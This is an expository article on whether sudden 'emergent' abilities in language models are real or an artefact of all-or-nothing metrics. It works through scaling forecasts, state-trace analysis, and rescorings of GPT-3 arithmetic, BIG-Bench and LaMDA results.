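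The forecasts covered only a small increase in scale, though. The largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and took about 2.5 times as much computation to train. For questions that the small models rarely or never solved, Hu and colleagues also used the loss on a reference answer, so the predictions for individual questions are not based only on counted successes.

### Growth faster than the formula

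The formula failed on another group of tasks, in which a model had to infer an unusual rule from four examples. One task was to rewrite 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of these eight tasks, the success rate rose smoothly but faster than the formula allows, as if α increased with model size. Hu and colleagues call this "accelerated emergence". The other three tasks lacked data for one or two of the smallest models, which failed all 100,000 attempts.

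Hu and colleagues prove that if each step of a task follows the formula and all the steps must succeed, progress on the whole task can slow down relative to the formula but never accelerate. Gains on the fast-improving steps help at first, and then the slowest-improving steps hold the model back.

Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain several internal mechanisms, or circuits, that can each solve the task. If each circuit follows its own version of the formula and the best one determines the result, performance gains accelerate when a faster-improving circuit overtakes the others. A two-circuit curve fits the data better than a straight line, but this is weak evidence because the curve has four adjustable numbers and was fitted to at most seven model sizes. They call their own test of this explanation superficial.

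### Spending fewer attempts

Estimating small success rates takes less computation if one assumes something about how difficulty varies between questions. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that the success rates on individual questions follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit this distribution to the number of successes and attempts on each question, so no successes in ten attempts is weaker evidence that a question is hard than none in a thousand. They then use the fitted distribution to calculate the expected best-of-k score for values of k too large to test directly.

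They also spend more attempts on the hardest questions, because easy ones provide little information about rare successes. Across several datasets, their predictions from a total of 10,000 attempts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 attempts per question. However, the method assumes that the model has some chance of solving every question, so it cannot show whether a model could ever solve a question it has failed every time.

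### Four models or forty

Even exact scores can appear to jump if the models are far apart in size. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their arithmetic tests, OpenAI offered GPT-3 in only four sizes, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The largest model was 26 times the size of the second largest. If three-digit addition follows the power-law curve that the previous section fitted to GPT-3's published scores, the four versions would score roughly 0%, 0%, 1% and 80%. With forty sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis over the same range, each model would be 17% larger than the one before, and sixteen of them would score between 10% and 80%.

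Adding models does not make up for a small test. Those sixteen scores would be less than five points apart on average, while the standard error of a score near 50% on 100 questions is five points. The overall rise would be visible, but some larger models would score below smaller ones by chance.

Developers rarely train dozens of sizes of one design. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead pooled 77 openly available models from 21 families. Because the families differed in how efficiently they used training compute, the researchers compared models by their results on standard benchmarks rather than by compute alone. They condensed each model's results into three numbers, which captured about 97% of the variation, and used these to predict its score on other tasks.

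Ruan and colleagues examined four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. When many models were included, the scores followed smooth S-shaped curves. For the two non-arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. For arithmetic, they fitted the curves only to even weaker models, because many of the 47 were already nearly perfect. The predictions were often accurate, and predictions they published in advance also held for later models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

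Predictions based on training compute were much less accurate. The study mainly shows that supposedly emergent abilities improve smoothly relative to other abilities. A model that suddenly improved at everything would move along both axes and could still lie on the curve. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each model family, their main measure of general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. This is some evidence against such a jump, but most families had only a few models.

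### Guessing floors

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses every answer scores about 25%. If it knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores about 25% + 75% × s. Knowing 1% of the answers adds only 0.75 points, far less than the standard error of 4.3 points on a 100-question test.

A multiple-choice test needs about 13,000 questions for that gain to equal two standard errors. An open-ended test, where a lucky guess is very unlikely, needs 300 for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. If the share of questions the model can answer without guessing is ten times smaller, the multiple-choice test has to be a hundred times longer and the open-ended test ten times longer.

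PassUntil does not solve this problem, because a model guessing among four options succeeds after four attempts on average. Hu and colleagues restrict the method to tasks on which random guessing scores zero. Repeated attempts can show that a model picks the right option 30% of the time on one question, but the excess over 25% might come from a slight preference for that option's position. Averaging over many questions with the options in random order would remove the effect of that preference.

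Longer tests do not help if the model always gives its most probable answer and a wrong option remains more probable than the right one, as in the earlier example of a model whose accuracy stayed at zero.

A model that gets 100,000 attempts can also occasionally answer open-ended questions correctly by chance. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film titles were common words, such as "It", that even a weak model might produce by accident. Large and small models had similar success rates on these questions, so including them would have hidden some of the improvement on the others.

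### When a measurable trend gives no warning

Small models often have indistinguishable scores on hard reasoning tests. This leaves no ranking to learn from, as Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. Measuring small success rates can restore a ranking, but that may not be enough to predict when a model will become useful.

Suppose a model succeeds 0.001% of the time and one ten times larger succeeds 0.1% of the time. Several smooth curves pass exactly through both points:

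| Assumed curve | Forecast for a model ten times larger again | Tenfold increases needed to go from 0.1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Power-law model, exp(−c·N^(−α)) | 1.6% | 4.5 |
| Logistic curve in log model size | 9% | 1.5 |
| Straight line on a logarithmic score axis | 10% | 1.3 |

If the next model reached 50%, all three forecasts would be far too low, even though the measurements were perfect and the ability had been improving all along. Testing more small models could help rule out the power-law curve, but it would hardly help choose between the other two, which are almost identical at low success rates and diverge only once the score is substantial.

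A trend in small models can also change as they grow. Hu and colleagues tested no model with 10 billion parameters or more, and they fitted curves to the accelerating tasks without predicting any new results. They warn that a circuit with little influence in small models could become dominant in larger ones, in which case a curve fitted to the early improvement would underestimate the larger models' performance.

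## How comparing several readouts can tell a real jump from an artefact

A large test and closely spaced models can confirm that a score jumped, but not why. The underlying quantity may have jumped, or the scoring transform may have turned a small change into a large one. A second readout of the same outputs can often show which happened, because it transforms the same underlying quantity differently.

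### What survives a change of scale

Suppose two readouts, g₁(θ) and g₂(θ), are continuous and strictly increasing functions of the same underlying quantity θ. If θ jumps at some model size, both readouts jump at that size, because a higher θ always gives a higher score. If θ does not jump, neither readout can, because a tiny change in θ never gives a sudden change in score.

If the first readout jumps and the second does not, then θ did not jump, because inverting the second transform recovers θ and gives a continuous result. The jump in the first readout must come from its own transform, perhaps from a pass mark, or from something else that affects only that readout.

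The ranking of the models also survives any such transform, but the relative sizes of their gains do not. Here are four models that improve by 20 percentage points at a time:

| Model | Chance of one right answer | Chance of two right answers in a row | Natural log of the chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% | −1.61 |
| 2 | 40% | 16% | −0.92 |
| 3 | 60% | 36% | −0.51 |
| 4 | 80% | 64% | −0.22 |

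Progress is steady in the second column, accelerates in the third (gains of 12, 20 and 28 points) and slows in the last (gains of 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29).

The chain rule of calculus gives the reason. If R(t) = g(θ(t)) is the readout at time t, then

R′ = g′(θ)·θ′

R″ = g″(θ)·(θ′)² + g′(θ)·θ″.

The second derivative of the readout, R″, measures its curvature. When θ rises at a constant rate, θ″ is zero, so all the curvature comes from the transform. The claim that progress is accelerating is therefore incomplete without a stated scale.

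### Why a kink survives better than a curve

Suppose θ is continuous at time t₀, but its slope changes there from v to w. The chain rule applies separately on each side. The readout's slope is g′(θ₀)·v just before t₀ and g′(θ₀)·w just after, where θ₀ is the value of θ at that moment. Dividing one by the other cancels the transform:

slope after / slope before = w/v.

If the pace of progress doubles, the slope of every readout doubles at the same moment, as long as the readout's transform is smooth and not flat there. A smooth change of the horizontal axis, such as from compute to its logarithm, doesn't affect the ratio between the slopes just before and just after that moment, because it multiplies both by the same number.

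A transform with a sharp corner can create a bend that isn't in the underlying data. Suppose a tester corrects a model's multiple-choice accuracy for guessing and reports any negative result as zero. The corrected score stays at zero until accuracy passes the guessing rate and then starts to rise, even if accuracy improves steadily throughout.

The main practical difficulty is that the result holds only for slopes right at the kink. Suppose per-step accuracy rises by 2 points a month until it reaches 90% and by 4 points a month after that. On ten-step tasks, exact match gains 7 points in the month before the kink and 19 in the month after, a ratio of 2.7 instead of 2. Measuring over a quarter of a month on either side lowers the ratio to 2.2. But if per-step accuracy had risen by 2 points a month throughout, comparing the five months before 90% with the five months after would also give a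 ratio of 2.7. An analyst who compares average slopes over long periods can therefore mistake ordinary curvature for a kink.

### Five models and a ten-step task

The following example has two versions. In case A, per-step accuracy improves fairly evenly across five models. In case B, it hardly changes across the first three and then leaps. Exact match is the tenth power of per-step accuracy, assuming that the steps are independent:

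| Model | Case A: per-step accuracy | Case A: exact match | Case B: per-step accuracy | Case B: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 70% | 2.8% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 80% | 10.7% | 62% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 90% | 34.9% | 90% | 34.9% |
| 5 | 97% | 73.7% | 97% | 73.7% |

Exact match rises sharply in both cases. Per-step accuracy never rises more than 10 points from one model to the next in case A, but in case B it jumps 28 points between the third and fourth models.

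Exact match is also a poor guide to where the jump in case B occurs. Its largest gain, 39 points, comes between the fourth and fifth models, where per-step accuracy rose by only 7 points. The real jump comes one model earlier, where exact match rises by 34 points. Using the largest rise in exact match to locate the jump would give the same place in both cases, which is wrong for case B.

Exact match can distinguish the two cases, because its tenth root is the per-step accuracy. The third model scores 10.7% in case A and 0.8% in case B, a difference that even a 100-question test would usually detect. But the same test has little chance of distinguishing 0.6% from 0.8%, and without the second and third models, the scores in the two cases would be identical.

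Even case B is less clear-cut than it looks, because per-step accuracy is only one possible scale. In log-odds, the four gains are 0.04, 0.04, 1.71 and 1.28. The last two are similar in size on this scale, which looks more like faster improvement after the third model than a single leap. The rule about jumps applies exactly only to true discontinuities. With five separate models, a jump is a gap that is large relative to its neighbours, and transforms change the relative sizes of gaps. Training more models between the third and fourth would show whether the gap persists or breaks up into smaller steps.

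Case A's jump in exact match still matters to anyone who needs all ten steps done correctly. Calling it an artefact means only that per-step accuracy did not change as suddenly.

### Plotting one readout against another

All of this assumes that the two readouts depend on a single quantity. Psychologists face the same problem when they compare people's scores on two tasks, since they cannot observe memory or attention directly. In 1979 Donald Bamber proposed a test of this assumption called state-trace analysis. Researchers plot one readout against the other, with one point for each person, condition or model, and check whether all the points lie on a single curve. Model size and release date do not appear on the plot.

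Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, set out the proof. If the first readout is x = g₁(θ) and g₁ is strictly increasing, then θ = g₁⁻¹(x). The second readout is therefore

y = g₂(g₁⁻¹(x)),

which is an increasing function of x if g₂ is also increasing. All the points must lie on one rising curve, whatever the transforms are. No pair of points can be discordant, meaning that one model scores higher on the first readout and lower on the second.

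In the five-model example, every point from cases A and B lies on the curve y = x¹⁰, so state-trace analysis cannot distinguish the two cases. It tests whether one quantity could explain both readouts, not whether that quantity jumped. The S-shaped curves that Ruan and colleagues found have the same limitation.

The plot is more informative when points fall off the curve. Suppose a sixth model gets 85% of steps right but scores 40% on exact match, because it makes most of its mistakes on a few questions. It has lower per-step accuracy than the fourth model but a higher exact-match score, so no single quantity that raises both readouts can explain both models' results. The models also differ in how their errors cluster. Similarly, models that correct their own mistakes could form a second curve above the first if the horizontal axis showed first-try accuracy.

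A single rising curve is weaker evidence for one underlying quantity than a departure from such a curve is for more than one. Ashby and Bamber show that one varying quantity could have produced any single rising curve, but that two can produce a plot of any shape, including that one. Two abilities that happened to improve together would therefore look like one. The range of the data also matters, because a curve that rises and then falls looks monotone if every point comes from the same side of its peak.

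A single quantity can also produce a discordant pair. Ashby and Bamber give the example of a model of how people sort objects that vary in two features. As people pay more attention to the first feature, they do better on a task where only that feature matters. On a task where both features matter equally, they improve until their attention is evenly divided and then get worse. Plotting the second score against the first gives a curve that rises and then falls, even though only the share of attention changes. Ashby and Bamber therefore recommend looking for any single curve, though a rising one is much easier to test for with few points.

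Sampling error can also make two metrics rank a pair of models in opposite orders. If two models get 90% and 91% of steps right, the better one has roughly a one-in-four chance of a lower exact-match score on 100 ten-step questions. A single reversal between similar models therefore means little, but sampling error is unlikely to explain one where the scores differ by several standard errors on both metrics.

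Finally, the number of quantities that vary in a system can differ from the number of mechanisms inside it. Ashby and Bamber describe a cannonball's flight with two numbers, its horizontal and vertical speed. One observer might see a single process governed by Newton's laws, while another might treat the gunpowder and the angle of the barrel as two processes. A state-trace plot cannot settle that disagreement or show how many circuits a language model uses for arithmetic.

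### Differences that a change of scale removes

Psychologists also have trouble comparing changes that start from different levels. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment that tested people after 5 seconds and after 20 seconds, under two conditions. The share of correct answers fell further under one condition. Whether people forgot faster under that condition depends on how the quality of a memory relates to the chance of a correct answer. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship. Two implied faster forgetting under that condition, one implied equal rates, and one implied slower forgetting.

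The same thing can happen with language models. Suppose a new training method raises one family's score from 10% to 20% and another's from 40% to 55%. The second family gained more in percentage points (15 against 10) but less in log-odds (0.61 against 0.81). We can't tell from these scores which family the method helped more without an argument for using one of the scales.

If the first family had started behind the second and finished ahead, that would be true on every increasing scale. Loftus calls this a crossover interaction, and shows that it is the only kind of interaction that can be interpreted when the transform is known only to be monotone. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), surveying the field 33 years later in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call interactions without a crossover "removable" because they depend on the scale of measurement. Psychologists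 have nevertheless often inferred separate mental processes from removable interactions. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* criticises this inference, arguing that it assumes mental variables map linearly onto test scores and that this assumption is probably false.

We can draw some further conclusions if we know which way a transform curves. Loftus works this out for curves that flatten as they rise, and the chain rule extends the argument to changes of pace. Exact match on a task with several steps curves upward as a function of per-step accuracy, so g″ is positive. If a rising exact-match score slows down, R″ is negative, so θ″ must be negative too, meaning that growth in per-step accuracy also slowed. Best-of-k curves the other way, so if a best-of-k score accelerates, the success rate on single attempts must have accelerated. An accelerating exact-match score or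 a slowing best-of-k score is ambiguous. In case A, for example, exact match accelerated all the way to the fifth model even though the last gain in per-step accuracy was the smallest.

With an S-shaped transform, such as the logistic curve, even these conclusions are justified only if all the scores come from one half of the curve. Loftus points out that such a curve is no better than an unknown monotone one, because it bends upward in one part and downward in another.

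### Same level or same date

Comparing several developers' scores on the same test can also show whether a kink comes from the scale. A scoring transform depends on the level of the score, not the date, so a kink it causes will appear at the same level for every developer, even if they reach that level at different times. If the whole field speeds up, for example because everyone adopts a new training method at once, every developer's scores will bend on the same date, at whatever level each has reached.

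For example, suppose two developers' scores each rise by 1 point a month. Developer X starts at 15% and developer Y at 5%. The two explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Where X's scores bend | Where Y's scores bend |
|---|---|---|
| The scale becomes steeper at 20% | Month 5, at 20% | Month 15, at 20% |
| Progress speeds up in month 10 | Month 10, at 25% | Month 10, at 15% |

The check needs a second developer's scores, because X's scores reach each level on only one date. It also fails if both developers reach 20% in the same month, so it is most useful for comparing a leader with a developer who trails well behind.

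The same reasoning works for gradual curvature. An increasing transform maps the range from 40% to 60% onto one fixed range of the underlying quantity. If one developer took four months to go from 40% to 60% in 2024 and another took two months in 2025, the second made the same underlying gain twice as fast on average, however the transform stretches that part of the scale. This does not prove that the field sped up, since a developer who follows others can copy their methods. The comparison is also impossible at the frontier, because the best score in the world passes each level for the first time only once.

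A real change in pace may also depend on the level of ability. If models became useful for developing their successors once they reached a certain ability, each developer might speed up at about the same score but on a different date. A bend in the scale would produce the same pattern. A second readout with a different transform helps distinguish the two, because a real change in pace should still appear on it, while a bend that belongs to the first scale should not.

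An artefact can also shift every model's score on the same date. In April 2026, for example, the ARC Prize Foundation changed the human baselines for ARC-AGI-3, so identical play received a different score than before. Before attributing a shared jump to progress, one should therefore check whether the questions, the scoring program or the software around the models changed at the same time.

### A procedure for comparing readouts

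The readouts should all score one fixed set of outputs. If a researcher reruns the models for the second readout with a different prompt or more room to reason, any disagreement between the readouts may come from the new conditions. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore kept GPT-3's answers and changed only the scoring, replacing exact match with token edit distance, a count of the changes needed to correct an answer. Researchers who save the probabilities as well as the answers can choose from more readouts later.

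Researchers should choose the readouts, and write down what each is supposed to measure, before looking at the curves. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a real emergent ability should appear under "all reasonable metrics", which leaves open what counts as reasonable. The assumptions above suggest that a reasonable readout should be continuous and strictly increasing in the quantity under dispute, and should have a meaning apart from the shape of the curve it produces. The readouts should also transform that quantity in usefully different ways. Per-step accuracy and the average number of wrong steps make a poor pair, because one is a linear function of the other.

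The next step is to check that each readout can show a change at every model size. For the first two models in case A, exact match on 100 ten-step questions cannot reliably separate 0.6% from 2.8%. But those questions contain 1,000 steps, so the per-step readout has a standard error of about 1.5 points and easily separates 60% from 70%. A readout that is flat because it is at its floor or ceiling should not count as evidence against a jump.

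*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them before claiming emergence. An average over easy and hard questions can mislead even when the scoring is sound. If three successive models score 60%, 50% and 55% on the easy half of a test and 10%, 20% and 40% on the hard half, their averages are 35%, 35% and 47.5%. The average stays flat and then jumps, even though scores on the hard half rise with each model.

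Training a model several times with different random seeds, which set its starting parameters and the order of its data, shows whether a jump comes from the model's design or from chance in a single run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, recommends this comparison. It reports that abilities generally appear at similar stages across seeds, although some runs differ substantially.

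The last step is to compare a smooth curve with a broken one. The broken curve will usually fit better because it is more flexible. Two straight lines and the location of the break require five adjustable numbers, as many as there are models in the example. It is fairer to fit both curves to some of the models and compare their predictions for the rest. The held-out models should include some close to the supposed break, since both curves may agree elsewhere. If the researcher searched for the most impressive break, the test has to include that search, because random variation will produce an impressive break somewhere.

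### When the comparison fails

Two readouts can show the same jump because both depend on the same threshold. If a model always outputs its most probable token, a tiny shift in probability can correct a digit, which improves both exact match and a count of wrong digits. Scoring the same text in several ways cannot reveal this threshold, because it was applied when the text was generated. At least one readout, such as the Brier score or the loss on the correct answer, should therefore be computed from the probabilities themselves.

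Readouts can also disagree because they measure different things. A model may become better at solving a problem while giving less probability to the wording of a reference answer. Its success rate would then jump while its loss on that wording stayed flat or got worse, and calling the jump an artefact would be wrong. A state-trace plot can reveal such cases if it contains discordant pairs, but not if the two abilities improve together.

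A floor effect can hide a real jump. If per-step accuracy rises from 10% in one model to 40% in the next, exact match on a ten-step task rises only to 0.01%, and both models will score zero on almost any test. Requiring a real jump to appear in every readout would therefore mean rejecting this fourfold gain in per-step accuracy.

The comparison is also uninformative if researchers choose the readouts after seeing the result. For any finite series of rising scores, there is a continuous, strictly increasing transform that makes the gains equal. In case B, mapping 60%, 61%, 62%, 90% and 97% to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with straight lines between the points, removes the jump. Another transform would put a jump into case A. So the existence of a scale on which progress looks smooth, or sudden, is not evidence that it is.

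Even a well-chosen set of readouts measures only behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that a model's behaviour and its internal mechanisms can change at different times, and that one can change more abruptly than the other. They consider it an open question which sudden changes in behaviour reflect changes in those mechanisms.

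## The tests on GPT-3 arithmetic and BIG-Bench

Researchers had compared several measures of the same models' performance before anyone called emergent abilities a mirage. Srivastava and colleagues (2022), who created BIG-Bench, found that the log-probability of correct answers improved smoothly with model size even where accuracy jumped. Wei acknowledges this in his defence of emergence.

Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison on six BIG-Bench tasks that they considered emergent for LaMDA. The loss on correct answers fell on all six, even among models of up to 27 billion parameters that scored close to random. They took this to mean that the smaller models were improving, but they still thought that a lack of partial credit was "at best an incomplete explanation" for emergence, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where a model only has to pick an option.

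Schaeffer and colleagues answered that picking an option also involves a threshold. They turned the BIG-Bench observation into predictions and tested them on GPT-3's arithmetic, BIG-Bench's published results and image models. The language models they used are long superseded, but the work was influential and won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023.

### Rescoring GPT-3's sums

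For the first experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered at the time. After seeing two worked examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. The researchers collected answers in two ways, by always taking the most probable token and by drawing tokens at random. Random drawing avoids the hidden threshold in the first method.

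Under exact match, scores on four- or five-digit answers showed the familiar sharp rise with model size. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the model's answer. This is roughly the number of wrong tokens, so it is nearly linear in per-token accuracy. On this measure, performance improved gradually as models grew.

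Berti and colleagues object that edit distance can reward answers that are badly wrong. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is only one edit away although it is off by 7,000. Other wrong answers to the same sum show how little edit distance has to do with numerical error, if each digit is one token:

| Model's answer | Exact match | Token edit distance | Numerical error |
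|---|---|---|---|
| 9724 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9725 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2724 | 0 | 1 | 7,000 |
| 7249 | 0 | 2 | 2,475 |
| 9999 | 0 | 3 | 275 |

The experiment was meant to find out whether the chance of getting a digit right improves gradually. For that purpose, 2724 deserves more credit than 9999 because three of its four digits are correct. Edit distance would be a poor measure for someone who wanted approximate answers.

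A more serious problem is that edit distance can improve without any improvement in arithmetic. If the correct answer is 9724, a model that answers 5861350 is seven edits away, and a larger model that answers 5861 is only four edits away. The larger model still has no digit right and has only learned how long the answer should be. Such gains could account for part of a gradual rise among small models. Counting correct digits only among answers of the right length would help separate these gains from improvements in arithmetic.

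Even so, the prediction that edit distance would give a gradual curve could have failed. The power law fitted earlier to GPT-3's published scores on three-digit sums implies that the four models would get an average of about 3.0, 3.0, 2.4 and 0.2 of the three digits wrong. Edit distance would then be nearly flat across the two smallest models and improve most between the two largest. A gradual curve on the harder sums is therefore evidence about how these models improved.

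Researchers disagree about how gradual the curves are. Berti and colleagues replotted them and found irregularities in both tasks, for example on four-token answers. They also complain that Schaeffer and his co-authors judged by eye how well their formula fit the data, without error bounds or statistical tests. With only four models, it would be hard to test the fit much more rigorously, or to tell whether the improvement between the two largest was gradual or sudden.

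When a model adds, a missed carry can make more than one digit wrong, so tokens are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede. This weakens the p^L explanation of why exact match rises so steeply, but it affects the rescoring much less, because the average number of wrong digits is the sum of each digit's chance of being wrong, whether or not mistakes tend to occur together. The formula was also fairly accurate in practice. As the target grew from one token to five, exact match fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as Schaeffer and colleagues had predicted.

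### Whether the metric was chosen in hindsight

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected to the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, arguing that accuracy is the natural metric. Researchers had adopted it before they knew how the curves would look, so nobody could have picked it to produce emergence. Edit distance entered the debate after researchers knew about the leaps, and someone who can choose a metric afterwards can make almost any leap disappear.

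Another commenter replied that partial credit is an obvious thing to want, regardless of any debate about emergence. They argued that people mark students right or wrong largely because it is easy and because no one can read the probabilities in a student's head. They conceded that multiple-choice grade is a fairly natural metric but thought exact match was less so. They also predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would keep showing gradual progress on most benchmarks, which, if it held up, would be evidence against mere curve-fitting.

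The order in which people chose the metrics matters because it limits how far either side could have tailored its choice to the result. But a natural metric can still distort the apparent pace of improvement. Exact match is a sensible way to mark a sum however it affects the shape of a curve, and whether it is the most important score is a separate question.

### Testing GPT-3 on more sums

When Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 on extra sums, all four models did better than chance on both tasks, as they had predicted.

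A model can beat chance at four-digit addition while getting almost every sum wrong. Two four-digit numbers can add up to any of about 18,000 totals, so a random guess is right about 0.006% of the time. A model that answered one sum in a thousand correctly would do 18 times better than chance and still be useless as a calculator. A model that could work out only the last digit, and guessed the rest, would do ten times better than chance.

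Berti and colleagues point out that the accuracy axis also changed from linear to logarithmic between the two charts, which makes the last part of the rise look smaller. By their reading, accuracy on answers of three to five tokens still rose from under 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model, which they consider a significant jump.

Both sides are partly right, because they are testing different parts of the 2022 definition. Better-than-chance scores are evidence against the claim that smaller models lacked the ability, but they don't make the later rise less steep. For a user who needs correct sums, the 175-billion-parameter model was much better than the next-largest model, however the scores are plotted.

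### Counting metrics in BIG-Bench

Outsiders could not query most of the other models with claimed emergent abilities, so for their second experiment Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published BIG-Bench results. They argued that if emergence came from the scoring rather than from the models and tasks, it should appear mostly under a few metrics.

To find candidates, they used a formula from the BIG-Bench paper, which they call the emergence score. For models in order of size, with scores y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

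sign · (max y − min y) / √median((yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²),

where the sign is positive if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst. The formula divides the total range by the typical step between neighbouring models, so it is large when most steps are small and one is huge. Srivastava and colleagues called it "breakthroughness". They paired it with a measure called linearity, which, as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) sets out, has a mean where breakthroughness has a median. One large step inflates the mean but hardly affects the median, so a leap lowers linearity and raises breakthroughness.

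The median has a drawback, which a few made-up series bring out:

| Scores of successive models | Emergence score |
|---|---|
| 0%, 30%, 60%, 90% | 3 |
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 90% | 8.5 |
| 5%, 7%, 5%, 7%, 90% | 42.5 |
| 5%, 5.1%, 5%, 5.1%, 90% | 850 |

The last two series contain nearly the same jump, but their emergence scores differ by a factor of twenty because of small fluctuations before it. If the first four models all scored zero, the median step would be zero and the emergence score infinite. Exact match often produces such runs of zeros on hard tasks, so the formula partly measures whether scores are stuck at the metric's minimum.

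The second series comes from Berti and colleagues, who say that Schaeffer and his co-authors counted only emergence scores above 100. They find this too strict and suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify. The threshold is certainly strict, because a percentage can range over at most 100 points, so the typical step has to be smaller than one point. But their own example, which scores 8.5, would fail the looser standard too, and with so few models it is hard to distinguish a steep rise from a leap.

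By this measure, Schaeffer and colleagues found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. Because a high score only suggests emergence, they also examined a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. Those abilities appeared under four metrics, with more than 92% under either multiple-choice grade or exact string match.

That percentage means little without a count of how often BIG-Bench used the two metrics, which Schaeffer and his co-authors don't give. If 90% of all the scores used those two metrics, about 90% of the emergent abilities would appear under them even if the choice of metric made no difference. If only 60% did, a score under one of them would be nearly eight times as likely to show emergence as a score under another metric. The count of 5 out of 39 has the same weakness. Some of the 39 look specific to one kind of task, such as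 a gender-bias score, and researchers who applied a metric to only a handful of tasks had few chances to see a leap.

Schaeffer and his co-authors have a partial answer because BIG-Bench often scored one task in several ways. If a task showed a leap under exact match but not under its other metrics, it would not matter how often each metric was used. A table of such within-task comparisons would have been much stronger evidence than the totals.

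They also warn that a search this wide will find some leaps by chance. They estimate that BIG-Bench offers about a million combinations of task, metric and model family, but their figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to only 88,000, and the total is lower if each task uses only some of the metrics. The warning still holds, since one false leap per thousand combinations would produce 88 false leaps. But chance is a poor explanation for rises as large as the one in GPT-3's addition.

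### LaMDA and the Brier score

BIG-Bench made LaMDA's outputs available, which allowed a direct test. Schaeffer and colleagues picked tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence under the multiple-choice grade metric and rescored them with the Brier score. The leaps disappeared. This result is their reply to the argument that all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain leaps on classification tasks. BIG-Bench already included the Brier score among its metrics, so it was not created to make emergence disappear.

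The test covered only three tasks, according to Berti and colleagues. They add that one task, matching Swahili and English proverbs, did not look emergent under the original metric either, which leaves two clear cases.

Brier scores can also improve smoothly without models getting better at choosing the right option. Suppose a small model answers questions with two options, giving the right option 99% on half of them and 1% on the other half. A larger model gives the right option 51% on the first half and 49% on the second. Both models get half the questions right, which is no better than chance, but the average Brier score falls from 0.98 to 0.50 only because the larger model is no longer overconfident.

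Something like this may have happened with LaMDA. In their own analysis of three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right ones, which they attributed to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. So some of the gradual improvement in the Brier score could come from these less extreme probabilities. One could check by comparing the probability each model gives to the right option relative to the wrong ones.

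*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examines 12 BIG-Bench tasks on which accuracy rose steadily and 6 "breakthrough" tasks on which it rose suddenly. It plots accuracy against each model's perplexity on held-out text, which is e to the power of the loss, so lower is better. On the breakthrough tasks, accuracy climbed steeply once perplexity dropped below 8. At about the same point, the gap between the perplexities of correct and incorrect options began to widen in models with 30 and 175 billion parameters. This gap is continuous, so right-or-wrong marking cannot explain why it started to grow there.

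### Making image models look emergent

In their third experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce emergence on purpose. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, no one had reported sudden abilities in them.

They first trained small autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it, on CIFAR100, a standard collection of photographs. As they widened the narrow layer, the average squared error fell smoothly. They then defined a new metric, the share of test images with a squared error below a cutoff. With the cutoff at 0.003 or 0.004, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this kind of effect to an athlete in training, whose jump height increases gradually while her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply.

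The other two tests used all-or-nothing scoring. In one, transformers, the type of network behind language models, classified handwritten characters, and their accuracy on single images rose gradually with model size. When a model had to classify several images in a row correctly to earn any credit, the curve closely resembled that of a published emergent ability. A third type of network, which recognised handwritten digits, showed the same pattern, especially when the researchers left large gaps between model sizes.

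These demonstrations prove that a metric can make a curve look emergent, but not that this happened in language models, because two curves can have the same shape for different reasons. The researchers were also free to choose the cutoff for the autoencoders.

The single-image results raise a problem for the explanation of multiple-choice emergence. Classifying one image is scored much like a multiple-choice question, with full credit if the most probable label is right and none otherwise. Yet accuracy rose gradually, presumably because different images became easy at different model sizes. The three experiments do not explain why the questions in an emergent BIG-Bench task would instead become easy at about the same size.

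### A claim that softened

In their preprint of May 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in a Stanford HAI news article, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), which quotes him as saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments do not support that much confidence, because none of them used small models to forecast the score of a larger one.

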